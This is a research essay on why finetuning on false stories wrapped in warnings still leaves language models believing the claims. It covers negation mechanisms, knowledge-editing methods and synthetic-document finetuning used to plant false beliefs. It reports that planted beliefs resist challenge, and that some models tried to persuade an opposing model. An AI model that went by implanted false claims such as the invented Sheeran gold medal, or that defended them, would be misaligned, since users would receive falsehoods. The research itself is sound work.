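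One could measure whether warnings move the key by running the Sheeran documents with and without their warnings and comparing the activations at his name and just before "gold". Theory gives some reason to expect a small difference. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a very simple transformer, attention learns to suppress irrelevant context while the MLP stores the link between subject, relation and answer. A warning that doesn't change the next word is close to irrelevant in this sense. But a model with dozens of layers that can reject the claim when it reads the warning in a prompt must carry the warning forward somehow, so the warning probably leaves some trace in the key.

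## How models compute negation when they read it

Whether a model retains a denial after finetuning may depend on how the word "not" changes its activations as it reads. If a denial changes the internal state from which the model stores a fact, the stored fact should change too. In 2026, several groups traced negation through small open-weight models and found that "not" merges with the words it negates well before the model settles on an answer. A warning in a separate sentence doesn't have to merge with the claim it refers to.

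### A word with no answer of its own

Models recall facts largely by adding up contributions, so "Colosseum" and "country" each make "Italy" a more likely answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Process Negation* that "not" doesn't fit this pattern. In the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely. But "not" can come before any concept, so by itself it doesn't favour any particular animal.

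A model can't handle negation by adding up a separate contribution from each word. Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to the score of every possible answer, and let $n$ be what "not" adds to "frog" minus what it adds to "dog". When the prompt asks for an amphibian, "frog" should score higher than "dog" without "not" and lower with it, so $n$ must be negative. When the prompt asks for a mammal, "frog" should score lower without "not" and higher with it, so $n$ must be positive. Since $n$ can't be both, a model that handles negation must compute something from "not" and the negated phrase together.

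*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) cites a finding that, in older models, a negation leaves a stronger trace on tokens within its scope (the part of the sentence it applies to) than on tokens outside it. Distance from the negation alone doesn't explain the difference. This matters for negation neglect because a claim lies outside the grammatical scope of a warning in the next sentence, however close the two are.

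### Suppressing an answer or building a new one

Zhou and colleagues consider two ways a model could handle the amphibian prompt. In suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. In construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that itself raises the scores of dogs and other suitable animals.

One study tested six base models (models with pretraining only) of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a negation. A model was counted as correct on a prompt if it scored the right answer above a wrong one. Accuracy was at least 91.8% on the positive prompts but only 45.2% to 57.6% on the negated ones. But in at least 95% of pairs, the negation moved the odds in the right direction. The negation evidently affects the models' computation, but something else often outweighs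 that effect.

The researchers then traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the last token of the phrase it negates. By layer 4 of 32, a simple classifier can detect the negation from that token almost perfectly. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, then carries the combined meaning of "not" and the phrase to the final position. The output of these layers is often readable when projected onto the vocabulary. For example, the output for "not gas" promotes "solid", and the output for "not located near the ocean" promotes "inland".

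To count such cases, the researchers had another language model check the ten tokens that each middle attention layer promoted most and the ten it suppressed most. It found promoted words related to the negated concept in more than 80% of examples, and suppressed words related to the original concept in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely mainly on construction. The gap between the two percentages probably overstates the difference, since many more words count as evidence for "not in Asia" than for "Asia". Still, models do seem to rely more on construction. When the researchers inspected individual features in later MLP layers, the words those features promoted often made sense, while the words they suppressed mostly didn't.

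The errors come partly from attention heads in later layers that act as shortcuts, promoting "frog" because it often appears with "amphibian". The researchers switched off attention from a chosen layer upwards, which stopped those layers from moving information between positions. With the best choice of layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so the shortcuts can't explain all the errors.

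These shortcuts seem to form early. In checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply near the start of pretraining and then partly recovered. Finetuning on thousands of sentences that link a name to a profession could plausibly strengthen the same kind of shortcut, which may have happened with Brennan Holloway and dentistry.

### Through the relation to the answer

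The amphibian prompts concern general categories, whereas claims like the one about Sheeran concern a particular subject and a relation. Two further studies agree on the route negation takes through the model for claims of this second kind. *How Language Models Compute Negation* examined factual prompts in Gemma-3 and Qwen3, and found that negation first merges with information about the relation, then travels to the final position in the middle-to-late layers, rather than simply flipping the answer at the last moment. At the final position, it moves the model away from the original answer, in part by making the model attend less to the subject.

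Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced this route in more detail in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, mainly using Gemma 3 12B. They took pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" and swapped parts of the attention output between them to see which connections mattered. The effect of "not" went mostly to the words "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11 and reached the final position in layers 22 to 25. The direct connection from "not" to the final position had little effect.

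Negation changes the model's internal state at the final position in nearly the same way for every question. At layer 22, this change had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the mean change over all questions, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction. Subtracting the mean change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal therefore seems to be a general marker of negation, from which later layers have to work out a new answer.

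When a prompt calls for a city that is not the capital of Spain, models avoid "Madrid" in three ways. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain MLP neurons promote another city, such as Paris, and they tend to promote the same few candidates whichever answer the model is supposed to avoid.

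This last finding is hard to reconcile with a model that constructs the meaning of "not Y" from Y. The difference may come from the questions. "Not a gas" points to solids and liquids, whereas "not the capital of Spain" allows nearly every city, so a model needs only some city other than Madrid.

### Training a model to take "not" seriously

Larger models also fail at these questions. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated versions of questions that each had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer between 37.4% and 71.1% of the time. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these repetitions may be reasonable, since anyone asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might suspect a typing error.

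In Gemma, the negation mechanism still operates when the model repeats its original answer to a negated question, but more weakly. When the model handles the negation correctly, one attention head gives 36.3% of its attention to the subject in the plain question and 8.6% in the negated one. In failed cases, the share falls from 38.1% to 17.2%. Models also repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it originally, and when it is their top alternative.

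The researchers designed a training method to correct this, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score a model gives a token before the scores become probabilities. ALiT takes the change in logits that negation already causes and exaggerates it:

$$\tilde z = z(x) + \beta\,\big[z(x^{\mathrm{neg}}) - z(x)\big]$$

Here $z(x)$ and $z(x^{\mathrm{neg}})$ are the original model's logits for the plain and negated questions. The method uses the smallest $\beta \ge 1$ at which some other token scores higher than the original answer by $\alpha m$, where $\alpha$ is a constant and $m$ is the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the plain question.

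In an invented example, a model gives Madrid 10, Barcelona 6 and Paris 4 for the plain question, and Madrid 9, Barcelona 6 and Paris 8 for the negated one, so it still answers Madrid when the question is negated. Madrid's lead on the plain question was 4, so if $\alpha$ is 0.5, an alternative must beat Madrid by 2. Madrid's target score is $10-\beta$ and Paris's is $4+4\beta$, so Paris wins by exactly 2 when $\beta = 1.6$. If Madrid's original lead were larger, the correction would have to be larger too. Training then moves the model's answers to negated questions towards these targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain ones.

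Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from the PopQA benchmark. On unseen PopQA questions, the model then changed its answer in 96.6% of cases, up from 58.1% before training. On five other benchmarks, the share rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The new answers were nearly always of the right type, and the model's general ability hardly changed.

The result for ordinary supervised finetuning on example answers is perhaps more relevant to negation neglect. Finetuning raised the rate of changed answers on PopQA about as much as ALiT did, but the model learned to fit its training examples without computing what "not" excluded. Within each type of question, a single stock answer made up about 92% of the model's replies on average, up from 9% before finetuning. When the answer to be avoided was already the model's most frequent alternative, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2%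 to 18.8%.

ALiT improves answers to questions that contain a negation, where "not" is in the prompt when the model answers. This doesn't show that a model trained this way would remember the warnings around a false story, because those warnings are no longer in the prompt when the model answers.

### Matching a denial to a claim

A model that reads a denial in its prompt and then answers a question about it has to check whether the two concern the same event. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose a simple formula for this. Each sentence has a polarity $p$, which is $+1$ if it affirms an event and $-1$ if it denies one. Given several assumptions and one claim, the model should compute

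$$r = \sum_i m_i\,p_i\,p_c$$

where $p_i$ is the polarity of assumption $i$ and $p_c$ that of the claim. The term $m_i$ is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. The claim is true if $r = 1$, false if $r = -1$ and undetermined if $r = 0$. Given the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA", the claim "John visited PlaceA" gets $-1$ and is false, while "John visited PlaceB" gets 0.

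Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini behave much as the formula predicts. Each prompt contained three assumptions, only one of which matched the claim. Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption changed Qwen's preference between true and false 37 times as much as doing so in another assumption. For Phi, the ratio was about 15.

The researchers also looked for parts of the internal state that they could copy from one prompt to another to change the answer as the formula predicts. In Qwen, copying the claim's polarity worked in 88.1% of cases at the end of the claim but in only 13.3% at the position where the model answers. Copying whether the two polarities agreed worked more than 99% of the time at both positions, as long as the events matched. By the time Qwen answers, it seems to have replaced the separate polarities with information about whether they agree. The researchers found the part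 of the state that carries this information using "did not", but it also worked for "failed to" and "it is not the case that".

Not all models have these abilities, since four of the seven the researchers tried scored below 60% when the events didn't match. But Qwen3-8B, the model in which Penman found negation neglect, does have them. A model can therefore read denials well and still lose them in finetuning.

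The tests by Doan and colleagues put each denial in the same sentence as the event. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested context given in separate sentences. It used probes to measure how strongly four models represented a statement as true after different contexts. Supporting and contradicting contexts shifted the representation, but irrelevant ones also had a sizeable effect. A separate sentence can therefore change how a model represents a claim, at least while the model is reading both.

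### A truth probe with the wrong sign

Truth probes show how some models misread "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared two directions in a model's internal state. The first separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the second gets affirmative statements right but negated ones backwards. At layer 7, the second direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the first for about 10%. By the middle layers, the first accounted for the larger share. A model therefore seems at first to represent mainly whether the words of a statement belong together, and only later whether the statement is true.

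In some base models the general direction never fully takes over. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, where each pair had one true and one false statement. A true one is "The city of Bokaro is not in China", since Bokaro is in India. He measured how well models and probes told true from false with $d'$, a statistic from psychology:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})$$

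AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen false one, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 matches guessing, and a negative value means false statements usually score higher than true ones. The maximum possible $d'$ here was 4.54.

A probe trained on negated statements reached 4.54 in all six base models, so the information was present in them. But in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, a probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", classified negated ones backwards. Supervised finetuning on example conversations, the first stage of turning these models into assistants, corrected both the probe's classifications and the models' answers.

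| $d'$ on negated statements | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, finetuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple statements | −1.28 | 0.69 | −1.43 | 3.05 |
| The model's own answers | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

A $d'$ of −1.28 means that the probe scored a true statement above a false one only about 18% of the time. Laubrock's explanation is that the probe had learned whether the city and country belong together and ignored "not". He didn't test whether the models' answers follow the probe's direction on each statement. OLMo 2's answers can't follow it entirely, because they were more accurate than guessing and the probe was less accurate. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that whether a probe works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, and the change in the sign of $d'$ after finetuning supports this.

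Laubrock then copied internal states from the finetuned models into the base models to locate the repair. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 states of the statement's tokens transferred 82% of the repair. The share was nearly as high when the statement came before the question, so finetuning had changed how the model encodes a negated statement even when it has not yet processed the question. In Apertus, the repair was mostly in the positions after the statement. The finetuning data for both models included thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, which may have produced the repair, though Laubrock says his search of the data can't establish this.

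This kind of misreading does not seem to explain negation neglect. The base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 already sorted the negated statements perfectly, and models that read negation well still show the effect.

### From reading to storing

These studies all examine how models read negation. None traces how finetuning writes a negated fact into the weights, so any conclusion about storage drawn from them is an inference.

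If a model processes "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold" the way Gemma processes "not the capital of", then "not" has already merged with "win" by the time the model predicts "gold". The gradient step then makes "gold" more likely after a state that represents not winning, and a later question about who won the race doesn't produce that state. Local negation would therefore change the relation that the model stores.

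A separate warning doesn't change the relation. Attention can carry the warning over to the claim while the model reads, but the model can predict the claim's words without it. The warning can therefore affect how the model reads the claim and still leave nothing in the weights, which would explain why Mayne and colleagues found that local negation works and separate warnings mostly don't.

A simpler explanation for the success of local negation is that the model may just learn to write "did not" after Sheeran's name, in which case how it combines "not" and "win" hardly matters. The negation marker might also be too weak to change what a plain question retrieves.

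To separate these possibilities, researchers could finetune a model on locally negated documents while subtracting the negation signal from its internal states, much as Yoon and colleagues did at reading time. If the model then came to believe the claim, storage would depend on the merged "not". If it still denied the claim, the words "did not" would probably be enough. Researchers could also test the base version of Apertus, which gets negated statements backwards. Local negation should work less well in that model if what a model stores depends on how it reads the sentence.

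## What knowledge editing shows about facts cut loose from context

Knowledge editing alters what a model outputs about one subject by making a small, calculated change to its weights. The best-known methods deliberately remove the influence of surrounding text, so that the model gives the new answer in any context. Finetuning on documents with warnings seems to have a similar result by accident. Comparing the two can help show how much of negation neglect comes from how models store facts and how much must come from training.

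### Writing one fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into GPT models with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key for the Space Needle, finds a value that makes the model output "Paris", and changes $W$ so that the key retrieves that value.

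As mentioned earlier, the key is the activation that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over $N = 50$ short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

With the weights fixed, ROME uses gradient descent to find the value $v_*$, a vector that makes "Paris" the likely answer when it replaces the layer's output at the name. The search uses the random texts too, so the vector has to work after all of them. It also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", which helps preserve the model's other information about the tower.

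The last step replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is ROME's target value minus the value that $W$ currently returns for the key $k_*$. The change to $W$ is "rank one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. It makes $k_*$ retrieve exactly $v_*$ while disturbing the other associations in $W$ as little as possible.

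For any other input $q$, the edit delivers this share of the change:

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} q}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

In the earlier toy memory, the input has one number for the subject and one for the context. Suppose four random texts produce the activations (3, 2), (3, −2), (3, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (3, 0). If $C$ is the identity matrix, every input with a subject strength of 3 retrieves the whole value, whatever its context. If ROME had instead used a single text with the activation (3, 3), a bare question would retrieve only half the value.

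With a more realistic $C$, averaging matters even more. The inverse of $C$ gives extra weight to features that are rare in ordinary text, as warnings about fabricated stories presumably are. If the context number gets ten times the weight of the subject number, a bare question retrieves only 9% of the value stored under the key (3, 3). ROME without the averaging might therefore keep a fact attached to a warning quite well. Its designers chose to make edits independent of context, though the mathematics of the update did not require this.

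Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to which models initially assign low probability. After an edit, GPT-J preferred the false answer to the true one 99.9% of the time, and 99.1% on reworded prompts. On similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it preferred the true answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Finetuning one layer on the same statement worked about as well for the edited fact, but the model then preferred the true answer on similar subjects only 10.3% of the time.

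A ROME edit can change related claims as well as the edited fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL credited him with inventing the first vaccine.

### From one edit to thousands

Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with MEMIT. ROME requires the key to retrieve exactly the new value. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT minimises the squared error instead, which lets it solve for a whole batch of facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J) and, like ROME, averages its keys over random prefixes. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row.

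Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, added a safeguard for the facts that an edit should leave alone. They collect the keys of about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and compute a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$. Passing each change $\Delta$ through this projection gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the sampled facts keep their old values. (In practice this holds only approximately, because the method treats small numbers as zero.) The projection also affects context. If the trace of a warning lies entirely within the space that the sampled keys span, AlphaEdit removes it from the new fact's key.

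Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, largely confirmed the original scores. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B preferred the new answer 99.3% of the time. But its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so protecting a sample of keys does not protect everything else. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000, and the method's advantage was uneven across newer model families. Large-scale editing also weakened the models' general abilities and their refusal of unsafe requests.

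### Consequences the model does not draw

Editing one fact in a language model should also change the facts that depend on it. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, then Prince should also become Carminowe's brother. Since Prince founded Paisley Park Records, Carminowe should also become a sibling of the label's founder. Prince's mother should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects and test them with a benchmark of 4,000 edits, each with roughly 19 to 27 questions.

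The evaluation covered only successful edits and questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and editing methods. In GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on questions that combine the new fact with another one. Accuracy was much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting, when a question used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. An edit therefore still applies when the person is called by another name, but it often doesn't update other facts about the person's family.

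Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The models could work out many of the consequences of a fact in the prompt that they missed when an edit had stored the same fact in their weights.

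The same gap could help explain negation neglect. The documents state outright that Ed Sheeran won the race, but the model would have to infer from a separate warning that he did not. Local negation and corrections, which both reduced belief, remove the need for this inference.

Missing consequences could be peculiar to editing, so ordinary finetuning provides better evidence. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts and the description always came first in another 30, with 30 paraphrases of each fact.

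When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7% of the description-first facts correctly and 50.0% of the name-first facts. When the question reversed that order, it answered 0.1% and 0.0% correctly. For name-first facts, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Training on a larger dataset did not help, nor did including other facts in both orders. However, a model can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. ROME edits also work in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" takes two edits.

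This may be part of why warnings fail. When a story comes with a warning, the model learns to write whichever comes second after reading the first. Either way, it doesn't learn to give the warning in response to a question about the Olympics.

The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training on each text backwards, while keeping names intact. So a transformer can learn at least some of the links that ordinary training misses.

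### Answers in the wrong places

Edits can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome (*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, 2023). When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also gave Rome as Obama's birthplace. They call such edits "loud facts".

Standard tests had missed this because their questions about other subjects didn't mention the edit. The researchers took those questions from CounterFact and put the edited statement in front of each one. In GPT-J, the share on which the model preferred the true answer changed as follows:

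| GPT-J | Question alone | Edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 79% | 54% |

Reading a false statement makes even the unedited model worse, so the edit accounts for only part of the drop. That part is still sizeable, since ROME loses 46 percentage points and the unedited model loses 20.

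Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, looked at which parts of a question cause the leak. In their running example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. They then measured the probability that an edited model gives the edit's answer to a question where it makes no sense. In GPT-J, the average probabilities were these:

| Question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Plain finetuning |
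|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a further step: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.3% | 41.0% | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Same subject: "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.6% | 54.2% | 33.5% | 37.5% |
| Same relation: "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.3% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 56.5% |

ROME's results follow from how it builds its key. It computes the key from text that ends with the subject's name, so the key contains nothing about founders. Whenever a prompt mentions Microsoft, the memory returns a value that makes "Steve Jobs" a more likely output, even if the question asks for a date. Amazon produces a different key, so questions about it are mostly unaffected. Two edits about the same subject use almost the same key and therefore conflict. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work on resolving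 such conflicts.

With plain finetuning, by contrast, the false answer appears in response to prompts that share the relation as well as those that share the subject. This finetuning used a single statement, which is very different from training on thousands of varied documents. Still, it shows that gradient descent doesn't automatically tie a fact to its subject alone.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the leaks by adding a constraint that pushes the edited model to process the new fact as an unedited model does when the fact is in its prompt. With this constraint, ROME's figure fell from 41.0% to 11.1% on questions that need a further step and from 54.2% to 10.2% on questions about the same subject.

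Training on synthetic documents can also make facts too prominent, which is why Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages and tagged each document. They asked models trained without these precautions which false claim they had recently learned, and the models sometimes named the planted one. When asked about a true claim instead, the models named it about as often. The training had evidently made the claim prominent largely regardless of whether it was true.

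### Editing compared with training on documents

Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with prompting and SDF on 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that contradict basic science. For prompting, they wrote 20 system prompts per fact and kept the most persuasive one. For AlphaEdit, they broke each fact's background description into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit.

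The tests looked for effects of a planted fact on tasks that don't mention it. One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. The budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

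Models trained with SDF usually gave answers consistent with the planted fact, except for some of the most outlandish claims. Prompted models did equally well on many of these tasks. Slocum and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's edits failed to generalise, often planting one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

The researchers then challenged the beliefs by telling models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to an SDF-trained Qwen3-32B, at least up to about 1,200 tokens.

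The comparison is not entirely fair, because AlphaEdit's designers built it to replace one short answer with another, and these facts were detailed stories. Slocum and colleagues also describe their edits as changes to the MLP's first matrix, whereas Fang and colleagues edit the second. If that description is accurate, the experiment tested a variant of AlphaEdit. Slocum's team checked whether the method needed more data by writing many different versions of each edit, but this brought no consistent improvement.

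Their account of what went wrong helps in understanding negation neglect. One planted story was about the 2022 Kansas vote on an abortion amendment. An edit that mentions only "the amendment" leaves the model unable to connect it to the rest of the story. An edit that spells out the year, state and topic links the new answer to all those extra words as well as to the amendment, because the activation at the end of the subject carries information about the whole sentence so far. The best edits had very short subjects and objects, placed close together.

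Averaging over random prefixes can't fix this, because it removes only what differs between samples. The edit's own wording is the same in every sample, so it stays in the key. Context before a fact can therefore affect the key enough to matter, at least when it is in the same sentence.

### How far the analogy goes

The comparison by Slocum and colleagues counts against the idea that negation neglect occurs because finetuned claims are as shallow as edits. If they were, the model would have learned to produce "100m gold" after Sheeran's name as a reflex, unconnected to the warning or anything else it knows. But SDF, which loses the warnings, also produces claims that affect a model's reasoning several steps away. A claim can therefore be well connected to the rest of a model's knowledge and still lack its framing.

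The main tests of depth used documents without warnings, which leaves a gap in this argument. Mayne and colleagues found nearly equal belief rates with and without warnings, so the beliefs are probably similar in depth too. Running equivalents of the smart oven and bakery budget tasks on models trained on negated documents would test this directly.

The size of the update doesn't explain why edits are shallow either. Slocum and colleagues tried SDF with a rank-one LoRA, which has the same rank as a ROME edit, though LoRA usually changes many matrices and ROME changes one. After one pass through the 40,000 documents, the model's belief was much weaker than at rank 64, but after ten passes it was strong.

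The documents themselves probably matter more. Some SDF documents are likely to spell out consequences, such as hotter ovens wearing out sooner, so the model doesn't have to work them out. The Sheeran documents include a training facility and public arguments about its cost. The warnings come with no comparable detail. Unless the researchers add a correction, no document describes a world in which Sheeran stayed at home and somebody else won the medal. The variety that makes SDF effective therefore strengthens the claim much more than its denial.

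Two features of edited facts do seem to carry over to finetuning. Nief and colleagues found that finetuned models also depend heavily on the subject's name to retrieve a new fact, although the Microsoft example suggests that the relation can prompt retrieval too. Berglund and colleagues showed, without any knowledge editing, that finetuned models also miss links that the training text doesn't state.

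ROME's machinery doesn't carry over. Finetuning can change many layers at once, it reaches its result through thousands of small steps instead of one formula, and nobody chooses the key. Varied documents may still do some of the work of ROME's random prefixes. If $N$ documents each store the same value $v$ under slightly different keys $k_i$, their updates add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v\,k_i^\top = N\,v\,\bar k^\top$$

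where $\bar k$ is the average key. Real training is messier, since the errors shrink as the model learns, but this shows why a fact from thousands of different documents should come loose from the details of any one of them.

Averaging doesn't remove the warning, because every negated document has one. Suppose each activation has a subject strength of 3, a context number that varies around zero, and a warning strength of 1. The average is (3, 0, 1), which keeps the warning at full strength. As in the earlier toy example, a bare question retrieves most of the value only if the warning was already weak. So averaging can explain why a model loses the name of the newspaper that reported Sheeran's victory, but not why it loses the fact that every report was false. Either attention carries little of the warning to the claim, or training favours a key that leaves the warning out.

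## What the training loss rewards when a claim comes with a warning

Finetuning preserves a warning only if gradient steps write it into the weights in a form that affects later answers. The Vesuvius experiment showed that a model can predict documents with warnings equally well whether or not it treats the claim as true. The next-token loss therefore doesn't determine which of the two the model learns, so something else about training must.

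### The loss on a document with warnings

Take a document that consists of an opening warning $W$, a story $C$ that states the claim, and a closing warning $W'$. Added up over all its tokens, the loss has three parts:

$$-\log p(W)\;-\;\log p(C\mid W)\;-\;\log p(W'\mid W, C)$$

The first and last parts of the loss fall as the model gets better at writing warnings, while the middle part falls as it gets better at writing the story that follows a warning. If an enthusiastic endorsement replaced the opening warning, the model would still have to predict exactly the same words in the story.

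The gradient shows this more directly. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ at some position, and $x$ is the token that actually comes next, the loss at that position has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = x]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token that comes next and 0 for every other token. Training moves in the opposite direction, so it always pushes up the logit of the word in the document. If a model gives "gold" a probability of 5% after "Ed Sheeran won the 100m", the push on that logit has size 0.95. At a probability of 98%, it has size 0.02. A warning can make the push larger or smaller by changing the model's prediction, but it can't reverse it.

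An opening warning probably doesn't much reduce the training pressure to store the claim either, because it rarely contains the words the model has to predict. A sample Penman quotes refers to "the supposed preparation, and the ancillary details" without naming Sheeran, a race or a medal. The first time the story mentions the medal, the model has to get the word from its weights. Later it can copy the word from the earlier mention, so the model presumably learns the claim mostly from the early mentions.

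This could explain why Mayne and colleagues found no belief when they put a masked paragraph describing the claim in the user's message. The model can copy the claim from that paragraph, so the push towards storing it nearly disappears. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Slocum and colleagues tried several related changes, including adding a masked summary at the top of each document and masking the first third of the document, and some of them weakened belief.

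The closing warning cannot directly affect the activations at "gold", because attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. It can affect them indirectly, through training. When the model predicts the closing warning, it attends to the vectors at the claim's positions, so the gradient from that prediction reaches the computations that produced those vectors. This could train the model to mark the story as one that ends in a warning. But the opening warning already makes the closing one easy to predict, so the effect is probably small.

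### Two rules that fit the same documents

If every document about Sheeran's victory carries a warning, a model that always asserts the victory and one that asserts it only after a warning fit the documents equally well. A toy model with two weights shows which one gradient descent tends to reach.

Let the logit of the claim be

$$z = w_s\,s + w_f\,f$$

where $s$ is 1 if the text mentions the subject and $f$ is 1 if it contains the framing, here a warning. The probability of the claim is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both weights start at 0. In the training documents $s$ and $f$ are always 1, so both weights receive the same gradient, $p - 1$, at every step and grow together. When the logit reaches 4, each weight is 2, and the claim has a probability of 0.98. Without the warning only $w_s$ counts, so the logit is 2 and the probability is still 0.88.

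Any two weights that add up to 4 fit the documents equally well. With $w_s = 0$ and $w_f = 4$, the claim would have a probability of only 0.5 without the warning. Gradient descent instead reaches the solution nearest its starting point, because the two weights receive equal gradients.

Contrast cases can then be added, which mention the subject without a warning and require a logit of −2. Only $w_s$ is active in these cases, so it has to be −2, and $w_f$ has to be 6 to keep the logit at 4 in the original documents.

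| Training documents | $w_s$ | $w_f$ | Probability with the warning | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 4 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| A warning in every document | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| A warning in every document, plus contrast cases | −2 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The toy model predicts one word instead of hundreds, has no layers, and can't understand what a warning means. It also starts with no information about the claim, whereas the real models had already learned that Sheeran hadn't won. If $w_s$ starts at −4, both weights have to rise by 4, and the claim's final probability without a warning is only 0.5. On these assumptions, earlier knowledge should have protected the real models much more than it did.

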